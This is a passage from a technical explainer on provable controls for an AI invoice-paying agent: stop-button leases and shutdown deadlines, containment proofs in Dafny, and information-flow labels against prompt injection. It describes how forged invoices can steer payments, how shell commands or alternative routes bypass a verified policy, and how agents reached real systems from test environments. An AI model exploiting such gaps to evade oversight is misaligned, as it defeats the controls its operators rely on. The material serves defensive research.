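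The guarantee did not hold after the hardware changed. In *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS* (2017), Sewell, Kam and Heiser replaced the hand-entered loop limits with ones their tools determined automatically. But Arm stopped publishing how long its processors take to execute each instruction, and nobody could maintain the analysis without those figures. seL4 then lost any hard real-time guarantees, according to *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* by Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues. Arm later resumed publishing the figures for its simpler processors, but by then the kernel had changed too much for the old results to apply.

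Sillitoe and colleagues reported in July 2026 that they could again analyse the whole kernel, this time for RISC-V, an open processor architecture. Their calculation still uses placeholder values, such as ten repetitions for every loop, and they call the resulting times fairly meaningless. For one open-source processor, they are measuring instruction times in simulation and using a model checker to prove that no instruction can take longer than measured. They expect to finish in early 2027.

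For the invoice agent, a millisecond or two hardly matters beside a 60-second wait for the language model. The history of seL4 is more useful as a warning that timing proofs depend on the hardware. They have to be redone when the agent moves to a new server, though the proof that a payment goes only to an approved supplier can still hold.

### Why a network message has no deadline

The harness may well run in a data centre, in which case the bookkeeper's stop message has to cross the internet. Delivery over the internet has no guaranteed time limit, and the message may be lost, so no design that waits for it can have a provable shutdown deadline.

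Suppose the vendor promises a halt within D seconds. In one run, nobody presses the button. In another, the bookkeeper presses it at noon and the message takes D + 1 seconds to arrive. Until the message arrives, the harness has received the same information in both runs, so it can behave the same way. If it is working D seconds after noon in the first run, it can also be working then in the second, which breaks the promise. Sending the message repeatedly makes a long delay less likely but doesn't rule it out, because every copy may be late.

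The argument fails only if the harness would also have stopped in the first run, which means it has to stop whenever it receives nothing.

### A permission that runs out

Engineers call this a lease. The harness has permission to act for ten seconds at a time, and a small server connected to the stop button renews that permission. The harness requests a renewal every few seconds and checks before each tool call that its permission has not expired. When the bookkeeper presses stop, the server refuses all further renewals. The agent halts once its permission expires, even if no message reaches the harness, so a network failure also halts it.

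The ten seconds must run from when the harness sends its request. If they ran from when the reply arrived, a reply delayed a minute on the network would start the harness's ten seconds a minute after the server had granted them. The harness always sends a request before the server grants it, so counting from the request can only make the lease end early.

Suppose the harness's clock may run up to 1 per cent slow. By the time it has counted 10 seconds, 10 ÷ 0.99, or about 10.1, have really passed. The harness may start a tool call at the last instant of its lease, and the tool may then run until its 30-second timeout. The last activity therefore ends no later than

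10 ÷ 0.99 + 30 ≈ 40.1 seconds

after the last renewal. The server grants no renewals after the press, so the agent is also quiet within 40.1 seconds of the press. This sum assumes that an accurate timer enforces the timeout. If the same slow clock measures both periods, the limit is 40 ÷ 0.99, or about 40.4 seconds.

The sum does not include the language model's response time, because a reply that arrives after the lease has run out cannot start a tool call. The vendor could check the limit with UPPAAL, but clocks in a timed automaton never run slow, so the formal model would have to allow a little over 10.1 seconds for the lease instead of 10.

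The result depends on several assumptions:

- The clock really is no more than 1 per cent slow. If the harness runs on a virtual machine and the host suspends it for an hour, its clock may not count that hour.
- Nothing delays the harness between checking the lease and starting the tool. If the operating system pauses it there for a minute, the call starts a minute late. A check at the point where the payment leaves, like Khan's gate, narrows this gap.
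- The timeout ends the tool completely, including any other programs that the tool has started.
- The agent cannot forge a renewal, reset the clock or lengthen the lease.
- The button acts directly on the server that grants renewals. If the press has to cross a network to get there, the unbounded delay returns.
- Effect exclusivity holds, so the agent has no way to act that bypasses the lease check.

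A lease also means that any network failure of about ten seconds can halt the agent needlessly. A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but makes needless halts more common. For the invoice agent, a needless halt means a late payment, which does little harm. Elsewhere an abrupt halt can be dangerous, and Perez treats process plants as a separate case because operators have to shut them down in sequence.

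After 40.1 seconds the company's own tools have stopped, but money may still be moving. Once the bank has accepted a payment instruction, the bank carries it out on its own schedule, and whether the company can recall the payment depends on the bank. A job the agent started on another company's computer also keeps running, unless it too needs a fresh lease. We cannot calculate a limit on how long these effects last from the harness alone.

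The vendor can still limit how many payment instructions go out after the bookkeeper presses stop. Suppose the harness starts at most one payment a minute and has no other payments queued. Any payment instruction that a tool sends after the press must come from a call that began between 30 seconds before the press and 10.1 seconds after it. That window is shorter than a minute, so at most one such instruction can go out. If the harness also caps the amount of each payment, the bookkeeper knows the most she can lose after pressing stop, but not when the bank will settle the payment.

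### What laws and companies ask for

Existing legal duties are far less precise. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", but that wording contains no time limit.

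Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the finding suggests that a legal power to order a halt will often not be enough for agents.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large AI system to maintain the technical capability to stop running the system, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was still in committee on 2 September, according to The Next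 Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

The bill sets no limit in minutes or hours on how long a shutdown may take, so a company whose systems took a day to stop could argue that it had the required capability. The bill has many other deadlines. A company would have 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and it would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried the order out.

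On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its language models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down. That deadline applied to withdrawing a service. If the invoice agent had relied on one of those models, it would have stopped receiving replies, but a payment tool already running would have kept running.

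OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the most specific published practice. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass before anyone orders a pause, about 90 times as long as the lease needs to stop the invoice agent's tools. Neither period is guaranteed, because the first is only a target and the second depends on staff acting as expected.

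Like a lease, the rule does treat uncertainty as a reason to stop. OpenAI could turn it into a provable deadline by having software start a 30-minute timer with each alert and withhold further renewals when the timer runs out, unless staff have cleared the alert. With the invoice agent's figures and an accurate timer, the last tool activity would then end within 30 minutes and 40.1 seconds of the alert, even if nobody answered the page. The drawback is that every false alarm staff failed to clear in time would also cause a halt.

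OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction. In a reply to Congress, which Casar dates to 31 August, the company said it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's end goal for severe cases is a fully autonomous procedure. Neither account gives a time limit for the automated version.

OpenAI already offers outside developers a limited automatic stop. *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to OpenAI's programming interface, says the company can block a conversation only if the developer's software uses certain features, such as stored reasoning that links one request to the next. For other requests through the same interface, OpenAI can send an alert but does not stop the conversation, and it does not monitor requests through its older chat interface in this way. The harness receives a block as an error code. If the vendor has written the harness to respond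 to errors by switching to another company's language model, the invoice agent will keep running.

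## Can a proof guarantee that the harness blocks forbidden actions, whatever the language model asks for?

A stop button and a lease both limit how long the invoice agent can keep acting, but not what it does before it halts. Until then, the company depends on the harness to refuse any payment the agent should not make. In a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Moon and Varshney show how to prove that a harness refuses forbidden actions whatever the language model requests. They call the method containment verification.

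### A procedure with no body

The proof represents the language model as a Dafny procedure without a body, which can return any value of its declared type, `Action`. This type lists everything the agent can request from the harness.

Suppose the company wants the invoice agent to pay only listed suppliers, and to pay out no more than $10,000 in one session. The core of a Dafny description might look like the example below, which is not taken from the paper. It omits the class that holds the supplier list `approved`, the limit `cap` and the running total `spent`.

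```
datatype Action = Read | Reply(text: string)
  | Pay(payee: string, account: string, amount: nat)
datatype Event = MailRead | Replied(text: string)
  | Paid(payee: string, account: string, amount: nat)
  | NoEffect

method {:extern} AskLanguageModel() returns (a: Action)

method Step(a: Action) returns (e: Event)
  modifies this
  requires spent <= cap
  ensures  spent <= cap
  ensures  e.Paid? ==> e.payee in approved
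  ensures  spent == old(spent) + (if e.Paid? then e.amount else 0)
{
  e := NoEffect;
  match a {
    case Read         => e := MailRead;
    case Reply(t)     => e := Replied(t);
    case Pay(p, n, x) =>
      if p in approved && spent + x <= cap {
        spent := spent + x;
        e := Paid(p, n, x);
      }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the condition that must be true before the step, and the `ensures` lines are the conditions the step guarantees afterwards. Without the last `ensures` line, a harness that sent money and never updated `spent` would satisfy the cap.

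To prove that the total never exceeds the cap, Dafny has to show that if `spent` is at most `cap` before a step, it is still at most `cap` afterward. Reading mail, sending a reply and refusing a payment all leave `spent` unchanged. Just before the harness pays x dollars, it checks that the new total, `spent + x`, is at most `cap`. The total therefore stays within the cap in every case. For example, if the agent has paid out $7,200 and the language model requests $2,500 for a listed supplier, the harness pays and the total rises to $9,700. A request for $4,000 would bring the total to $11,200, so the harness refuses it.

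The declared types are part of the protection. `amount` has type `nat`, which contains only whole numbers from zero up. If it could be negative, the language model could request a payment of −$5,000, which would lower `spent` and allow another $5,000 of real payments. The code that turns the language model's text into an `Action` must therefore reject negative amounts, and it is part of the trusted base.

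### Matching a detailed harness to a simple one

A working harness tracks much more than a total. It might hold the conversation so far, its place in the mailbox and a ledger of individual payments. Moon and Varshney therefore first prove the policy for a simple description like the one above, then prove that every step of a detailed description matches a step the simple one permits. Specialists call this correspondence refinement.

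Moon and Varshney write both descriptions as labelled transition systems. Such a system consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions the language model can request, a set of boundary events and the possible steps. A step has the form

s → s′, labelled a / e

which means that if the language model requests action a in state s, the harness may produce boundary event e and move to state s′. A boundary event represents what crosses from the harness to the outside world, such as a payment leaving for the bank. A refused request produces an event with no outside effect. Every state must have at least one step for every action, so the harness always has some response.

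The policy, written Π(s, a, e, s′), is a condition on a whole step. For the invoice agent, Π holds if e is not a payment, or if the payee is on the list and the total in s′ is within the cap. Because Π covers the event e, a harness that logged a refusal but sent a forbidden payment anyway would violate it.

Two relations connect the descriptions. The relation R pairs states. Here it pairs a simple state with a detailed one when `spent` equals the sum of the payments in the ledger. The relation Q pairs events, for instance `Paid` with a message to the bank that contains the same payee, account and amount. The detailed harness refines the simple one if three conditions hold:

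- **R1.** R pairs the two starting states. The ledger is empty and the total is zero.
- **R2.** From any paired states, every step of the detailed harness has a matching step in the simple description for the same action. The two events are paired, and so are the two resulting states.
- **R3.** Whenever a simple step satisfies the simple policy, the matching detailed step satisfies the detailed policy.

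The theorem also assumes that the simple description obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions, which is the kind of fact the inductive step above establishes. It concludes that every run of the detailed harness obeys the detailed policy. The argument is an induction along the run:

1. Take any run of the detailed harness, with whatever actions the language model requested.
2. By R1, the two descriptions start in paired states.
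3. By R2, the first detailed step has a matching simple step for the same action, and both steps end in paired states. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and to every one after it. This builds a run of the simple description with exactly the same sequence of actions.
4. The simple description obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, including this one.
5. By R3, every step of the detailed run obeys the detailed policy.

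The argument does not depend on how the language model chooses its actions. The model may use the whole history, including earlier refusals, to change its approach. The argument also holds if the model chooses at random, because any run still contains one particular sequence of actions.

R2 can expose real defects. Suppose the vendor's harness enters a payment in the ledger only after the bank confirms it. When the first payment leaves, `spent` rises but the ledger does not, so the states are no longer paired and the proof fails. The same delay allows the language model to exceed the cap. With $7,200 already paid, it could request two payments of $2,500 before the bank confirms the first. The harness would approve both, because each alone fits within the cap, and the total would reach $12,200.

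Two other verified systems avoid this by recording an action before carrying it out. The checker in *Agenra* (2026), which runs as a Lean program, deducts from the agent's quota before the tool runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness component that records each approved call before sending it, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

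### What the payment rule lets through

The policy for the invoice agent restricts the payee and the amount but not the account number. A stranger's invoice could therefore lead the language model to request a payment that names a listed supplier but gives the stranger's account. The harness would send the money, and the Dafny proof would remain valid because every `ensures` line would still be true.

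The vendor could add a condition that compares the account with the one on file. It would be simpler to delete `account` from the `Pay` action and have the harness look the number up. The language model would then be unable to specify a fraudulent account. Moon and Varshney recommend such narrow interfaces and argue that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is.

Other bad payments would remain possible. A listed supplier might bill for goods that never arrived, or a forged invoice might lead the company to pay a real supplier money it does not owe. The language model could also spend the whole cap on trivial bills, and the harness would then refuse an urgent one. It could also cause a payment without using the payment tool, by sending a reply that asks a colleague to transfer the money, which the harness would record as `Replied`.

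Moon and Varshney limit their method to what they call boundary-enforceable properties, which are conditions on the requested action, the boundary event and the harness's own state. Whether the harness can enforce a rule therefore depends partly on what it keeps in its state. If each payment request included an invoice number and the harness kept a list of the numbers already paid, it could refuse duplicates. To refuse bills for undelivered goods, it would need delivery records from a source that the language model cannot alter. But no such record would let it prove that an e-mail is honest.

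In Sankar and colleagues' system, a policy written in Lean can require that something happened earlier, for example that the customer confirmed this exact exchange. The system takes the facts from the company's database and a trusted log, so an injected note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the decision. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program deciding whether to allow a call agrees with a separate mathematical definition of the policy.

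They also tested the system with five Qwen language models. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and guarded agents made none. The task success rate was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

On DTap, a set of prompt-injection tests, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Since the guard let through only calls that the policy allowed, the remaining attacks must have succeeded without executing a forbidden call. The guard also cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, under a policy that let the agents read data but not change it.

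A harness that refuses one action can also lead an agent to try another. Dantas and colleagues describe a study, which they caution nobody has yet replicated, of agents that carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A containment proof would rule out any route that breaks the written policy, but not an unsafe route that the policy permits because its author failed to consider it.

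### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A developer describes the agent as a graph. Each node does some work and names an action, and the framework's main loop follows the arrow with that name to the next node. The proof covers this loop, with an interface of four kinds of action. It establishes three invariants for every run:

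- Every file the agent reads lies inside a configured folder.
- Every tool the agent calls is on a list of allowed tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

The first two resemble the invoice agent's supplier list. The third keeps the loop from running forever.

Proofs of this kind used to take specialists a lot of time. Moon and Varshney automated most of the work with a pipeline itself built on PocketFlow. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, read the framework's code and wrote the specification, the formal models and the refinement proof, which Dafny then checked. If Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline could revise the proof but not the theorem.

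The researchers ran the pipeline on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran each workflow twice, once with the code hidden from the step that writes the safety property and once with it visible. Dafny accepted every final proof, but the pipeline's own checks missed a flaw in one specification. Checking each path through a workflow took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, and making the code visible increased token use by 25% to 56%.

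These figures suggest that proofs about small harnesses no longer need to be expensive, but they are weaker evidence about proofs for large harnesses. Moon and Varshney expect wider interfaces to need more proof cases, and they call interfaces with dozens of kinds of action the real engineering test. The proof applies to a Dafny version of the loop, which a compiler turns into Python, and not to PocketFlow's original Python code. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled version recorded only permitted events.

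Moon and Varshney say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. "Deductive" distinguishes it from work with model checkers, such as the search for deadlocks by Xia and colleagues. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes the claim harder to judge. It presents a small language for programming agents, with Lean proofs and a correctness result for its interpreter, and an interpreter that runs agent programs does much of what a framework does. The paper first appeared in February, about three months before Moon and Varshney's, although the Lean proofs may have come in a later version.

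Other verified components guard an agent's actions but are not frameworks, such as Khan's gate for cancelled runs and the authorization kernel proposed in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026). Moon and Varshney's claim is therefore defensible if it covers only general-purpose frameworks that existed before anyone set out to verify them, but too broad if it covers all software that runs agents.

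### Enforcing a rule and proving the enforcer

Two well-known systems also check an agent's actions before they happen, but with weaker guarantees. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the agent must ask the user before transferring money to anyone who is not a family member. The invoice agent could use almost the same rule, with the supplier list in place of the family.

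In tests, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent. It also stopped a robot agent from completing any hazardous tasks, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues do not prove that the software enforcing the rules and the Python functions implementing their conditions are correct. AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule covers. One of its available responses is to have the language model re-examine its own plan, which leaves the decision with the component the rule is supposed to control.

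*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does use a proof, but for a smaller part of the system. A language model writes a policy function in Python, together with conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a verifier called Nagini proves that the function meets those conditions. The harness calls the function before each action, but a language model fills in the function's arguments by reading the agent's prompt and output.

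For the invoice agent, the function might correctly reject every payee who is not on the list. But if a forged invoice misleads the language model that fills in the arguments, the function could receive a listed supplier's name while the agent pays somebody else, and the proof would still be valid. This mismatch cannot arise in the Dafny example above, because the harness checks the same value that it uses to make the payment.

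VeriGuard performed well in tests, but it is unclear how much the proof contributed. The system reduced attack success to zero on a benchmark of prompt injections and related attacks. A simpler defence, in which a language model checked whether each action complied with the policy, also reached zero, though the agent completed fewer of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added verification. On a separate set of web-browsing tasks, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, so the verified policy function did not guarantee that the whole system blocked every forbidden action.

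### Does the guarantee survive a more capable language model?

The ICML listing for Moon and Varshney's paper describes the guarantee as independent of the language model's capability, within the typed interface. According to the announcement of a seminar on their work, the proof applies even if the AI is superintelligent or adversarial. This is correct as a claim about the theorem, because a more capable language model can only choose a different sequence of actions from the same set.

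The company's actual risk can still grow, because a more capable language model may be better at finding harmful actions that the policy permits. The DTap results from Sankar and colleagues are weak evidence of this. With the guard in place and the policy and proof unchanged, direct attacks succeeded in 3.3% of tests with the smallest language model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and 11.0% with one of 9 billion. The rate was 3.7% with the largest, which has 27 billion parameters and comes from a later release.

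The guarantee also depends on effect exclusivity. Moon and Varshney point out that this assumption concerns ordinary code, so it does not become less true as language models improve. If the invoice agent's computer has an unguarded route to the bank, the assumption is already false, though a weak language model may never find that route. A company could therefore run an agent for years and discover the problem only after upgrading to a stronger model that finds it.

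Such gaps occur in practice. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached real systems from misconfigured test environments. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux kernel flaw that could give a program privileges it should not have, and that had existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed. They recommend running a verified harness inside a sandbox, which can limit the damage if something bypasses the interface.

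A general shell command causes a different problem, because it can make the guarantee almost worthless even when effect exclusivity holds. Suppose the vendor adds this action:

`Run(command: string)`

The policy might allow `Run` because the shell is on the list of permitted tools. Dafny could then prove that the agent uses only permitted tools, and the proof would hold for every possible command. One of those commands could contact the bank directly and pay a stranger. The payment would pass through the verified interface as command text, which the policy does not restrict.

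The vendor could try to restrict the text, as Wang and colleagues do for their coding agent. Their conditions look for signs of danger in a program's source code, such as a request to a website that is not on an approved list. They acknowledge that analysing how data moves through the program would make the check more accurate. Even so, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever contact the bank, so a checker that never misses a dangerous program must reject some harmless ones.

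Some agents are built around this kind of action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows that the simplest of them, Mini-SWE-Agent, runs each requested action as an operating-system command. Sankar and colleagues' system instead blocks tools whose effects it cannot model, including general shell commands. Such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped in DTap's attack tests. Blocking them is safe but would prevent many coding agents from doing their work.

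The invoice agent does not need a shell. If the bookkeeper wants it to convert currencies or add up figures, the vendor can provide a separate action for each task. Each new action adds a case to the proof, but these two would not give the language model another way to send money.

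## What can information-flow analysis prove about the data an agent reads?

A containment proof covers what a payment request contains, but not where its contents came from. If a stranger's invoice leads the language model to request a payment, the harness treats the request like one that began with the bookkeeper. Prompt injection exploits this. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should read as a single text, so it can mistake a sentence in an invoice for an order. A harness could scan each message for signs of an attack, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, argue that every such detector leads attackers to look for a new way around it and guarantees nothing. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of data came from, whatever it contains.

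### Labels that follow the data

Each piece of data carries a label. A simple scheme records whether the data is trusted and whether it is secret, which gives four labels. The invoice agent might use them like this:

| Label | Example | Can fill in a payment | Can go in a reply to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The company's address | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted, public | A stranger's invoice | No | Yes |
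| Trusted, secret | The company's bank balance | Yes | No |
| Untrusted, secret | A note combining the invoice and the balance | No | No |

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and secret if either piece was secret. In symbols,

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that covers both. Researchers call an ordered set of labels with this operation a lattice. Data may flow only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own.

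Labels can also be more detailed, such as the sets of permitted readers used in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). If the bookkeeper, the auditor and the director may read a contract, and the bookkeeper, the auditor and a supplier may read an invoice, then only the bookkeeper and the auditor may read a summary of both.

A tracker can trace which variables went into a sum in ordinary code, but not which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's reply. The safe rule is therefore to give the reply the combined label of everything in the prompt.

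Suppose an unknown sender mails an invoice for $1,900 from "Northgate Supplies". The label then follows the name through the harness:

1. The mail tool reads the message and labels its text untrusted.
2. The harness gives the text to a language model and asks for the payee, account number and amount. The reply inherits the untrusted label, so the name "Northgate Supplies" is untrusted too.
3. The language model requests a payment to that name. The label stays with the name however often the program copies it.
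4. Before the payment tool runs, the harness checks the label of every argument. The tool accepts only trusted ones, so the harness refuses the payment.

The refusal does not depend on how persuasive the invoice is. The check also stops the account-number fraud that the Dafny policy allowed, because the stranger's number came from the mail. It blocks genuine invoices too, but the bookkeeper can still get one paid if she types the supplier and amount herself and the harness takes the account number from the company's records.

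### What noninterference promises

Write x ~ₙ y for two inputs that agree on everything an observer at level n may see. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for every level n and all inputs x and y,

x ~ₙ y ⟹ P(x) ~ₙ P(y)

In words, hidden inputs cannot change what the observer sees.

For secrecy, the observer might be a stranger who sees only public data. The two inputs differ only in the company's bank balance, and the agent must send the stranger the same replies in both cases. Trustworthiness uses the same formula, but the observer sees only trusted data, such as payments. The two inputs differ only in what strangers have written, and the agent must make the same payments in both cases. If this holds, no message from a stranger can add a payment, prevent one or change an account number.

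Noninterference compares two runs. If an agent paid a stranger, you cannot tell from the log of that run whether it would also have paid him after reading different data. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of single runs, so noninterference is not a property in their sense, and formulas like those given to SPIN cannot express it directly.

An agent that pays the invoices it receives by mail has to let mail affect payments. Full noninterference for payments would rule that out, so the agent couldn't do its job. Practical systems therefore prove a weaker property or allow exceptions.

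### A leak through a branch that does not run

When a program copies the bank balance into a reply, the secret flows directly. It can also flow implicitly, through a decision:

```
if balance > 50000:
    reply("yes")
```

The reply contains no part of the balance, but its recipient still learns something about the balance. A tracker can catch this by labelling the program's current position as well as its data. Everything the program does inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret then counts as secret, so the harness refuses to send the reply.

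J. S. Fenton described a harder case in 1974. Adapted to the invoice agent, it looks like this:

```
flag = True
rich = True
if balance > 50000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    rich = False
if rich:
    reply("yes")
```

If the balance is $80,000, the first branch runs and makes `flag` false and secret. The second branch does not run, so `rich` stays true and public, and the agent sends the reply. If the balance is $20,000, the first branch does not run, so `flag` stays true and public. The second branch then runs and makes `rich` false, but `rich` stays public because nothing labeled secret influenced it. The agent sends nothing. The tracker finds no violation in either run, yet the stranger learns whether the balance exceeds $50,000.

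A purely dynamic tracker works only on the statements that execute. In the first run, `rich` is still true because a statement did not execute, so the tracker does not change the label on `rich`. An analysis of the whole program before it runs would cover both branches and mark `flag` and `rich` as secret. But that isn't possible if a language model writes new code during the run, because the complete program doesn't exist beforehand.

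A dynamic tracker can close most of the gap by preventing a program from changing public data inside a branch that depends on secret data. The program then halts at `flag = False` if the balance is $80,000 and continues if it is $20,000. Someone who can tell that it halted still learns one bit, a yes-or-no fact, and many proofs about information flow allow this leak by design.

### CaMeL and FIDES

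CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading untrusted data. One language model sees the bookkeeper's request but no untrusted data, and writes a program to carry it out. A second language model reads the untrusted data and returns values to the program, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks labels and checks them before sensitive calls. The first model writes the program before the second reads any invoices, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot add a step to the program. The instruction can still change the values the program uses, so CaMeL also needs labels.

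CaMeL has no theorem comparable to noninterference, and its developers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracker raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so Fenton's example leaks. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text made the value trusted.

FIDES, from a team at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides data from the language model. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can have the harness forward an invoice to the director without seeing the text, so the conversation stays trusted. When a task depends on what the text says, the model can send a question about it to an isolated language model. Ordinary code checks the labels before each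 tool call.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It considers one fixed sequence of steps, whose combined effect on stored data is a function g. If two stores d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on it too. This rules out leaks by direct copying but not what an observer can infer from which steps the agent took, so it doesn't cover even the simple version of the balance leak. They accept this because noninterference would in effect forbid any tool with public effects once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret. Their definition also treats the language model as a deterministic function, whereas real ones usually choose their words partly at random.

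The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hidden instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent loop running GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its label checks were off and none when they were on. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers examined these by hand and rejected them.

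The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company labeling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### A theorem about the program that calls the language model

LLMbda, a small language for programming agents, has the strongest theorem of the three. Its programs can extend a conversation with a language model, clear it, or make a temporary copy that is later discarded. A programmer can use these commands to have the model read a stranger's message in a separate conversation, so that the main one stays trusted. Every value and every conversation has a label. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so if the model had already read a stranger's message in that conversation, everything the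 code computes is untrusted.

Garby and colleagues prove that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means hidden data may affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else about its visible result. If a label check halts a run, that run counts as unfinished. "Probabilistic" means the theorem compares the chances of each result, because the same prompt can produce different replies.

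Suppose an observer sees only whether the agent ends by paying or by waiting, and compares two mailboxes that differ only in strangers' messages:

| Result | Mailbox A | Mailbox B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unfinished | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

The larger probabilities of paying and waiting add up to 0.9. Since this is no more than 1, the unfinished runs could account for the whole difference, and the two mailboxes pass. Suppose instead that every run finished, and the agent paid with probability 0.9 for one mailbox and 0.2 for the other. The larger probabilities would be 0.9 for paying and 0.8 for waiting, which add up to 1.7. The probabilities of paying and waiting can't total more than 1 for any single mailbox, so the strangers' messages must have influenced the payment.

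If μ and ν are the two lists of chances for finished runs, the definition requires a third list ω such that

μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and the total of ω is at most 1

The inequalities apply to each result separately. If every run finishes, μ and ν must be identical. Otherwise, half the sum of the gaps between them can be no more than the average chance of an unfinished run. In the table, these two values are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively.

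The proof constructs the ω that the definition requires by using a modified version of the language. Whenever a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, the modified version skips it and leaves a blank. Its results therefore cannot depend on hidden data, and it gives the same list, ω, for both mailboxes. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original language does, because skipping a computation can only remove chances to get stuck.

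Lean has checked the whole proof, and the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs is a function written in Lean. Another theorem shows that the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability given by the mathematical definition. Moon and Varshney's proof, by contrast, does not cover PocketFlow's code. CaMeL's tracking rules are defined only by its Python code, so a mistake in the code becomes part of the rules. In LLMbda, a mistake like the one with inserted text would have made the proof fail.

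The trusted base still includes Lean itself and the unverified code that contacts the language model over the network. The theorem about the interpreter also assumes each model reply comes independently from a fixed distribution. Garby and colleagues treat all data sources as part of the program, and the banking tools in their tests are simulations written in LLMbda. Connecting the agent to a real bank would add code the theorems do not cover, and effect exclusivity would again be an assumption.

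### Deliberate exceptions

An invoice agent must let mail influence payments. LLMbda's `endorse` command relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Declassification, the matching exception for secrecy, relabels a secret value as public. The company would need it to tell a supplier when a payment went out, because the date comes from secret bank records.

Each exception weakens the guarantee. If the agent's program endorses whatever payee it finds in a message, strangers can choose payees and noninterference no longer protects payments. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets still cannot influence public results, whatever strangers write and whatever the program endorses, except by affecting whether a run finishes. The same proof with the two parts of the label swapped would show that declassification, which weakens secrecy, does not weaken trustworthiness.

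Endorsement cannot make a value more trusted than the code that performs it. If the language model writes code after reading a stranger's invoice in the same conversation, that code is untrusted and its endorsements have no effect. But if an earlier step has already endorsed the invoice text, the model's next program runs as trusted code and its endorsements take effect. To prevent such chains of endorsements, Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a marked value again. They have built this version but have not yet defined or proved exactly what it guarantees.

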